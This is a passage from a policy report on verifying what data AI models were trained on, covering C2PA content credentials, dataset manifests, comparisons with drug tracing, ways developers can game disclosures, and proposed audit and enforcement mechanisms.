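The flood picture's credential is evidence that a certain camera took the picture on a certain day, but not that the photographer still owns the rights, which she may have sold to an agency. A developer also can't learn from an AI label or a record of origin whether it is allowed to train on the file.

### The training and data mining assertion

A separate assertion covers permission. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* lets the owner mark each of four uses of a file as allowed, not allowed or constrained. The uses are data mining, input to a finished model, training generative models and training other models. The working group separates the two kinds of training because generative models can make new works from the ones they train on. The photographer could therefore allow her picture to be used to train a program that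 detects flooded roads but not to train an image generator.

This assertion used to be part of C2PA's specification. In March 2024, Rosenthol, who works at Adobe, told a web standards mailing list that it had moved to a new group and was technically unchanged. That group is now part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), according to DIF's *Creator Assertions* page. An EU consultation still referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions" (TDM is text and data mining), and in January C2PA (2026) clarified that its specification contains no such assertion and that the subject is out of scope, although other groups may add their own. A crawler could therefore follow the C2PA standard and still ignore the photographer's wishes.

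The assertion records what somebody permitted, not what a developer did, and it doesn't prevent training. It could still be useful evidence, because if an inspector found a file marked "not allowed" in a training set, the developer could hardly say that nobody had objected. But the newspaper's small copy would have lost the objection along with everything else. Someone who copied the picture might also sign a new credential that allows training, and a program that checked only the signature would accept it. The working group has a separate identity assertion, which could help show whether the permission came from the photographer.

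### Datasets and models as ingredients

The same format can describe training data. Under C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a dataset stored in one file can have one credential containing its hash. If the dataset has many files, a top-level manifest can list the address and hash of each. This manifest is usually stored in a separate "sidecar" file, because ordinary dataset formats have no place for it.

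A model's manifest can then list the training dataset as an ingredient. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data, and a checkpoint can list the previous checkpoint and the data used since. In principle, somebody could trace an AI image to the model that made it, then to the model's training data, and finally to the flood picture.

The guidance says a language model's dataset may have trillions of items, but its worked example has one file each for training, testing and evaluation. Another example, for a model that finds brain tumours, gives the same hash for two model files and the training data, so it is only an illustration. A list of addresses and hashes for ten billion documents would take up a manageable one terabyte, at 100 bytes per entry. But as with other signed training records, somebody would still have to check the list against the training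 run.

### Where the chain to a whole corpus breaks

Credentials can support a claim about an entire training set only if four steps work, and all four are weak today. The files must have credentials, and whoever collects the files must preserve those credentials. The developer must then keep each credential linked to its file through filtering and conversion, and report totals that include the files without credentials.

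Few older files can have credentials from their creators, because the first consumer camera to support them was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and developers' web data goes back many years before that. AI generators now add them more widely. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which tested how social media platforms label AI content, found C2PA data in files from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway. C2PA counts more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, but these figures don't show what share of the web's files have credentials.

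Version 2.3 added a way to embed a manifest in plain text using invisible characters, but a developer that removes unusual characters while cleaning its data would probably delete the manifest too. Because language models train mainly on text, credentials are currently more useful to developers of image and video models.

Platforms remove many existing credentials. In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded the same AI-generated video to eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*. *Platform Transparency Falters* reports that only YouTube told users the video was artificial, in a hard-to-find notice, and that most of the platforms removed or ignored the credential. A test of one video doesn't measure the share of all uploads that lose their credentials, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also reports that most ways of uploading a file remove them, as do screenshots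 and re-encoding.

The link can break again inside the developer's own systems. A credential's hash covers a JPEG file, for instance, but an image model trains on numbers produced by decompressing and rescaling the picture, and those numbers have a different hash. Tokenizing a signed article causes the same problem. The developer could keep a table linking each training example to its original file, but outsiders would have to trust the table. Balan and colleagues suggest extending zero-knowledge proofs of training to cover the conversion from the original files. If an AI filter had removed some of the pictures, the proof might also have to cover the filter's decisions. Balan and colleagues call fully verifiable data processing an unresolved problem.

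A developer could still report totals for the credentials that survive, but files without credentials would limit what those totals prove. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 web images, 200 are AI-generated. Of those, 100 had a credential when they were generated, and 10 still had it after uploading. A developer that removed every image labelled as AI-generated would remove those 10 and keep the other 190. The share of AI images would fall from 20 per cent to about 19 per cent, although no remaining file would have an AI label.

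A missing credential therefore proves nothing about a file's origin. The file may be a real photograph from an old camera or an AI image from a generator that adds no credentials, or a website may have deleted its credential.

### What a valid credential leaves open

Like any signature, a valid credential shows who signed the record, not that the record is true. If someone points the Nikon at a screen showing an AI-generated flood, the camera can correctly sign the result as a photograph. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) treats credentials as evidence of how a file was produced and calls for independent evidence of the event it shows.

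The hash may not cover the whole file either. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specifications, explains that signers can exclude parts of a file from the check. Since version 2.2, the excluded parts can include ordinary metadata, such as the IPTC fields that store the creator's name and rights. If the signer excluded those fields, someone could change the name and the credential would still be valid. This matters to a developer that sorts pictures by the rights listed in their metadata.

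A flaw in the signer can cost honest photographers their proof of authenticity along with any forgers, as happened with Nikon. The company released its authenticity service for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a security flaw that let users get a valid credential for a falsified image. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It then revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that photographers could no longer use the affected credentials to prove where their images came from.

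Revocation works only if the people checking a file also check whether its credentials have been revoked. Horshack showed that other verification sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. A developer that had counted the affected pictures as verified would have to recheck them and correct its totals. If it had already trained on them, the correction wouldn't remove their effect on the model.

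### Restoring lost credentials and controlling the supply

Supporters of credentials say that a manifest can be recovered after a platform deletes it. A publisher can store a copy in an online repository and put an invisible watermark in the picture that points to it, so that software can read the watermark and find the copy. Software can also find the copy with a fingerprint calculated from what the picture looks like, which doesn't require changing the picture. Balan and colleagues describe DECORAIT, a registry that uses fingerprints to find the manifests of images that have lost them. A developer could search such a registry for every image it had collected and recover some of the lost permissions.

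This is probably the best answer to the problem of platforms, but it introduces new errors. Fingerprints aren't unique, so a search can return the wrong picture. If that happened once in 10,000 searches, a developer with a billion images would get 100,000 wrong histories. Watermarks can be forged, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that a forged one can lead to another picture's record. Watermark coverage is also uneven. In the files that *Drowning in AI Slop* examined, those from Gemini had both credentials and Google's SynthID watermark, while those from Grok had credentials but no SynthID.

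To address unreliable signers, C2PA runs a conformance programme that checks products against its technical and security requirements before they can get certificates from issuers on its trust list. This should make flaws like Nikon's rarer, but it can't stop websites from removing credentials or people from photographing a screen.

Credentials are more promising where a developer buys its data directly. A photo agency could sign a million pictures and deliver them, along with their manifests and training permissions, without going through a social media platform. The developer could check each signature on arrival, keep the manifests in sidecar files, and show an auditor that every picture in the delivery came from the agency. The agency's contracts with its photographers would still have to support the permissions. The auditor would also need separate evidence that the developer had trained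 on nothing else.

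## What the cases share, where they differ and how attestations can be gamed

In most of the nine cases, the party making a claim would also lose the most if others found it false. The cases differ in who else holds evidence and whether that evidence would reveal omissions. The table's "completeness" column covers the exhaustiveness claim, which is that the record leaves nothing out.

| Case | Claim | Who signs | Who checks | Test of completeness | Cost | Enforcement so far |
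|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug tracing | Where a pack has been | Each seller | Buyers, manufacturers, FDA | None, unless someone compares several firms' records | Software, scanners and staff; highest per pack for small pharmacies | Four warning letters; prison terms in one fraud case |
| European drug verification | A pack's number is genuine and unused | Manufacturer | Pharmacies, some wholesalers | Indirect: packs missing from the database raise alerts | Manufacturers fund the databases | Investigations of fakes; uneven supervision |
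| EU training summary | Kinds and main sources of data | Developer | AI Office, which may check the form | None | Staff time | Formal requests for information |
| California's AB 2013 | Answers on twelve topics | Developer | No agency named | None | Staff time | A court refused to suspend the law; appeal pending |
| Inspection of data and models | Particular works were in the data | Nobody; a court orders access | The other side's experts | Only if the order covers all the data | Years of work by lawyers and experts | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement |
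| Replay | This data produced this model | Developer or its recording program | A verifier who reruns samples | Good for large additions, poor for single works | Training up to 19% slower in one test | None |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same, without revealing the data | Developer | Anyone with the proof | Full, if the proof covers every update | About 500,000 times the cost of training, by one estimate | None |
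| Signed records and trusted hardware | This run read this data | Platform or chip | Anyone with the public key | Good, if the chip also vouches for the training program | Training 11–24% slower on one machine | None |
| Content credentials | Where one file came from | Camera, program or publisher | Anyone with the file | None | Little per file | Nikon revoked its certificates |

The best methods for testing completeness are still research projects. The heaviest penalties came in cases with much cruder evidence, such as the Safe Chain brothers' text messages and the lists of books that Anthropic had downloaded.

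European drug verification can check with almost no extra work whether its database is complete, because pharmacies also scan packs that are missing from it. AI training data has no such check, because an undeclared dataset doesn't turn up anywhere after training.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Because Botox comes in packs that can be counted, investigators could compare what the Texas spa had bought with what it had used, and the difference was the evidence. This doesn't work for text, because a publisher still has all its articles after a developer copies them. The number of items also depends on how they are counted. A news agency story that appears on fifty websites counts as one item if the developer removes duplicates and as fifty if it doesn't.

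A pack also keeps its number from the factory to the patient, whereas a web page gets a new hash when a developer strips out its menus. Drug repackagers do move medicine into new packs, but American law requires them to put a new identifier on each one. A developer that rewrites a text has no duty to link the new version to the old.

Finally, medicines pass between firms that each keep a record, so Gilead could compare a forged pedigree with its own sales. Training data has some similar records until it reaches the developer, since a publisher keeps its copy of a licence and a website can log a crawler's visits. After that, the filtering, mixing and training all happen inside one firm. A patient who opens a bottle may also notice the wrong tablets, but a chatbot's users can't inspect its training data in this way.

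Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice on a publisher's copyright claim against Google. He considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He accepted the questions about the chatbot's answers because Gemini had presumably used the articles to answer users. The opinion doesn't bind the court. If the court follows it, the publisher can pursue its claim about Gemini's answers, but not about training, which it can't observe.

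### Computation leaves a second record

Chip time is more like medicine than text is, because two training runs can't use the same hour on the same chip. When a developer rents chips, the company that bills for them also has a record. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing and usage records as ready for regulators to use now, although they don't cover chips that a developer owns.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how an inspector could use such records. A data centre lists everything its chips did, the inspector checks the list, and the data centre then shows that the chip-hours left over are too few for a forbidden training run. They are writing about treaties between states, but the same accounting could put an upper bound on how much undeclared data a company had used.

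A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the records imply 9 × 10²⁴, the extra computation would be enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. There might be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, but the developer would have to show records of them.

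This test is coarse because bills show hours rather than operations, and chips are often partly idle. A 5 per cent error in the estimate would hide 500 billion tokens, or several million books. The test would not help Mestre, whose dissertation is far smaller than that.

### Drug-law lessons that carry over

Phasing in duties would suit training data. American drug law started with manufacturers and ended with pharmacies, and the AI equivalent would start with companies that sell or generate data. It also makes sense to start with new training runs, because nobody can go back and properly record an old one.

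A central register would help too, as it does in European pharmacies. The EU's training summaries are scattered over company websites, and the AI Accountability Lab and Maynard each compiled their own lists. Maynard argues that the summaries are useful mainly when compared with each other, and that the most informative finding was which companies were missing. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for all submissions. This would expose missing and late documents, but not false ones.

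The third lesson is to act against the last buyer as well as the maker. The FDA sent the Texas spa a warning letter, although nobody accused it of making a fake. A law could likewise require banks and hospitals to use only models with a registered training record. They could check that the record exists and, if they have the model file, that its hash matches the record. Penalising them for false statements in the record would be unfair, because they cannot test those statements.

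A scan like the one at the pharmacy counter wouldn't work for AI training data, because the items must still be separate at the end, and training merges them all into one set of weights.

### Answers too broad to be wrong

An attestation can pass every formal check and still mislead. The simplest way is a vague answer, like "may include" in the California disclosures.

Blankvoort and colleagues found an extreme example in Microsoft's data summary for its Phi-4 model. When asked whether it had used public data, the company answered, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." This doesn't answer the question, even if it is true, but a program that checked only for empty fields would have accepted it.

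A reviewer can catch such answers by asking whether they would still be true if the facts were the opposite. Microsoft's sentence would be true whether the model was trained on public data or on no public data. The reviewer could then ask for something specific, such as the list of websites in the developer's crawling records, and compare it with the logs of a few of those sites.

### Models and stages outside the record

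A record can be accurate about one model or stage of training and omit an earlier one that matters more. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3-3B gave no details of the earlier model it was made from. Blankvoort and colleagues assumed that the earlier model predated the EU's rules, and they didn't mark the summary down. The omission may well be legal, but readers can't use the summary to identify all the training data behind SmolLM3.

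The opposite problem is a record that covers too much. OpenAI states that its summary for GPT-6 Astra applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) has similar wording. The GPT-6 Astra summary lists the latest date of data collection as 6 August 2026. If OpenAI trained a later release on data from October, the summary would predate some of that release's data until OpenAI updated it.

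To detect either problem, a verifier needs a chain of records that links the model in use to its starting weights and to each later stage of training. A gap in the chain shows which data the attestation can't cover, but it doesn't prove that the developer hid anything.

### A false origin under a valid hash

A hash can't show whether a label was true when the developer committed to it, so a folder of unlicensed books marked "licensed" before the commitment will pass every later check against the hash.

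In a documented case from the drug trade, a licensed wholesaler lent its name to Safe Chain's unlicensed supplier. Huang and colleagues simulated a similar fraud for training data in their experiment with paraphrased clinic conversations. Shen and colleagues warn that developers could "relabel, reprocess, or cherry pick datasets" instead of using less sensitive data.

An auditor could check for false labels by picking entries at random and asking each named supplier to confirm that it delivered that file under that licence. If 300 answers all matched the labels, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the labels were false. But a supplier might lie too, as Safe Chain's did, so the auditor would sometimes have to check with the supplier's own suppliers.

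### Content that arrives through another model

A developer can truthfully say that a document isn't in its training data even if a rewritten version is in there. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, measured how well this hides the source. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, an open model, on Wikipedia articles and another on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. They then ran five membership inference tests on both copies, using the original articles.

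| | Model trained on the originals | Model trained on the rewritten articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a test ranks a used article as more suspicious than an unused one | 97–100% | 52–60% |
| Used articles found, at a 5% false positive rate | 85–100% | 0–10% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent in the first row and 5 per cent in the second, so most of the tests had become almost useless.

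Li and colleagues also developed a way to restore detection. The rights holder doesn't know how the developer rewrote the text, so a second model rewrites samples in 23 broad styles, such as news or song lyrics. The method keeps the five styles in which the suspect model continues the text most confidently. It then rewrites the suspected articles and unused ones in each style, runs an ordinary membership test, and refines the best style. This consistently improved detection on three families of open models.

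These results come from fine-tuning, where the ordinary tests were already nearly perfect. They are much weaker on text from pretraining. The method also needs the suspect model's probabilities. Because it searches for the style that best separates the two sets of articles, the rights holder should confirm the result on articles not used in the search.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to use text from other models. OpenAI declares that it used "specialized internal and third-party models" to generate data for GPT-6 Astra, for instance in languages with little training text. It doesn't name the third-party models or describe their source material. If one of them had rewritten newspaper articles, the result would still count as synthetic data. *Position* (2026), a paper on privacy claims about synthetic data, makes the related point that disclosure alone can't specify which privacy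 risks such data reduces, or how.

An auditor would therefore need the prompts and source texts behind the synthetic data. Watermarks could help detect undeclared use. Shen and colleagues suggest that a company could mark its model's output and then test whether a competitor had trained on it.

Contractors create a similar gap. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals who produce examples of real office work. If one of them reused a confidential report from a former employer, OpenAI could honestly describe the result as commissioned work because it wouldn't know. Only the contractor's files, or someone who had worked for that employer, could reveal the source.

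### What a fine is worth

Some developers may not want an accurate record. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. If that company has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and paying the full amount, the expected cost of breaking the rule is €30 million.

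Complete disclosure can cost more. Let *F* be the fine and *p* the chance of paying it. Let *L* be a copyright bill, and *q* the amount by which full disclosure raises the chance of having to pay that bill. Hiding the data is cheaper if:

*p* × *F* < *q* × *L*

If *L* is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement and a dollar equals a euro, the expected fine on the left side is 30 million. Hiding is then cheaper if disclosure raises the chance of a settlement that size by more than 2 percentage points. At the settlement's price of about $3,000 a book, 10,000 books would cost as much as the expected fine.

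The published summaries are consistent with this reasoning. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of them mentioned any data source involved in current lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information about scraped websites in Anthropic's summaries. These omissions are only weak evidence of a motive, since vague answers also take less work to write.

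The settlement may overstate the risk for a developer that got its data lawfully, because it concerned pirated copies rather than the training itself. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, reports that the US government argued in a New York court that AI training is fair use. If the courts agree, developers will have less reason to hide their use of books they bought, but that would not reduce their reason to hide pirated ones.

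Getting caught may also cost the company more than the fine, because the European Commission can restrict a model's sale. If the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it €500 million in revenue.

The calculation treats the company as one person who knows all the odds. But nobody knows *p* or *q* very precisely, and many people follow the law without calculating anything. The company's interests can also differ from its staff's, because the company pays a fine with its own money, while an executive who signs a false statement may face personal consequences, as Safe Chain's owners did.

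### Insiders and laws against deception

Hiding a large dataset usually takes several people. Suppose 20 employees know about it and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. In the example above, this would raise the expected fine from €30 million to about €190 million. If only five employees know, the chance falls to 23 per cent.

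Real colleagues don't decide independently, since they share loyalties and fears. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but find their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, citing strong precedent. Safe Chain's compliance director repeatedly warned the owners without stopping them, which suggests that people need somewhere outside the company to report. The EU's whistleblower tool is open to people who work with AI providers, according to 高, so it could presumably take reports from contractors' staff too.

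Competitors can help enforce laws against deceptive statements. Shen and colleagues think false statements about datasets could prompt suits under California law, much as food companies sue each other under the federal Lanham Act. Developers can avoid such suits by giving vague answers, so these laws would work much better alongside a disclosure form that requires yes-or-no answers.

### Commitments filed before or during training

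One proposal is to require developers to send a regulator a commitment to their data before each training run. The commitment could be the top hash of a Merkle tree, which takes up only 32 bytes. It would reveal no trade secrets, and the developer couldn't swap in a different dataset in a later dispute.

The filing wouldn't show what the developer trained on. A developer could also file commitments for ten datasets and later present the least incriminating one, unless each filing named a particular training run. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to file commitments throughout the run.

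The regulator would also need rules on keeping the data, since a commitment is of little use once the files behind it are gone. Such rules can conflict with other duties. For example, Anthropic's settlement requires it to destroy its pirated books, and after that nobody could check them against an old commitment.

### Confidential access for regulators

A regulator with confidential access could inspect data that a developer would never publish. The developer would have less reason to hide things, because it wouldn't be handing evidence to rivals or to every possible plaintiff. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both sides have checked, where a verifier could run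 tests without taking the material away.

Limited capacity is the main obstacle. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The AI Accountability Lab's list of published and missing summaries has 126 entries, or 3.5 per staff member. Searching even one developer's data can take months, as it did in the OpenAI lawsuit.

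Secrecy also has drawbacks for everyone else. A novelist would learn nothing from a confidential inspection unless the regulator could tell her the result, and the public would have to trust that the regulator had done the inspection properly.

### Licensed auditors

Governments could license private auditors to do the inspections, as they do for company accounts. Auditors could pay for specialists whom agencies struggle to hire, and could gain experience by inspecting many developers. Shen and colleagues say that government agencies have few if any AI experts, and recommend policies that support outside parties able to analyse the data.

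If developers choose and pay their auditors, however, an auditor that finds too many problems may lose customers. The regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee. Auditors would also see only the records developers showed them. A licence is useful only if the authority withdraws it from those who abuse it.

### Safe harbours, and ways to make silence expensive

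A safe harbour would limit copyright liability for developers that fully disclosed their training data. This would directly reduce *L*, the bill that makes hiding data attractive. If the limit applied only to works that developers listed, they would have a reason to list everything, since they would remain fully liable for anything they left out.

This would take away part of authors' claims without their agreement, and the worst offenders might gain the most. A complete list may also be impossible to compile if it has to state each work's legal status. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this objection to California's AB 412 in an article on Techdirt's *ai training* page. He points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, and that owners can register some works without showing them publicly. A list of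 files and web addresses would be more practical, and authors could search it themselves.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that developers pay collectively for the content they train on, because individual licences can't cover most of it. Such a system could also make disclosure less risky. If a developer owed the same amount whether or not it listed a particular book, it would have less reason to leave it out.

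Lawmakers could instead discourage silence with a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court assumes that a developer used a work unless the developer proves otherwise. The publisher in the Gemini case would have benefited from such a rule. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) counts the presumption among the major barriers to data access that the EU's present system avoids. Biga also argues that copyright can protect creators through a model's outputs as well as its inputs. The objection to the presumption has some force, because proving that a work was absent requires a complete record of the training data, and few developers have one.

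### Combining the methods

Harack and colleagues write that all verification tools are imperfect, so verifiers often have to combine them. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. If each of three independent checks misses half of all violations, together they miss one in eight. But if all three rely on the developer's own inventory, a false inventory can cause all of them to miss the same violation.

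A regulator could therefore choose checks that draw on records from different organisations. The developer would file a commitment before and during each run. Its cloud provider would report the chip-hours, an auditor assigned by the regulator would rerun a random sample, and suppliers would confirm a random selection of licences. A developer that trained on trillions of undeclared tokens would then need to deceive the auditor and explain the extra chip-hours, while one that mislabelled the books in its training data would need its suppliers to lie about the licences.

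Parts of this could start soon, because filing a hash and telephoning a supplier require no new technology. Reruns are harder. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests to detect data and code designed to fool a partial rerun, and Scher and Thiergart call the necessary trusted computers "a tall order". The expense would also be hardest on small developers, as the expense of scanners is on small pharmacies, so a regulator could begin with the largest training runs.
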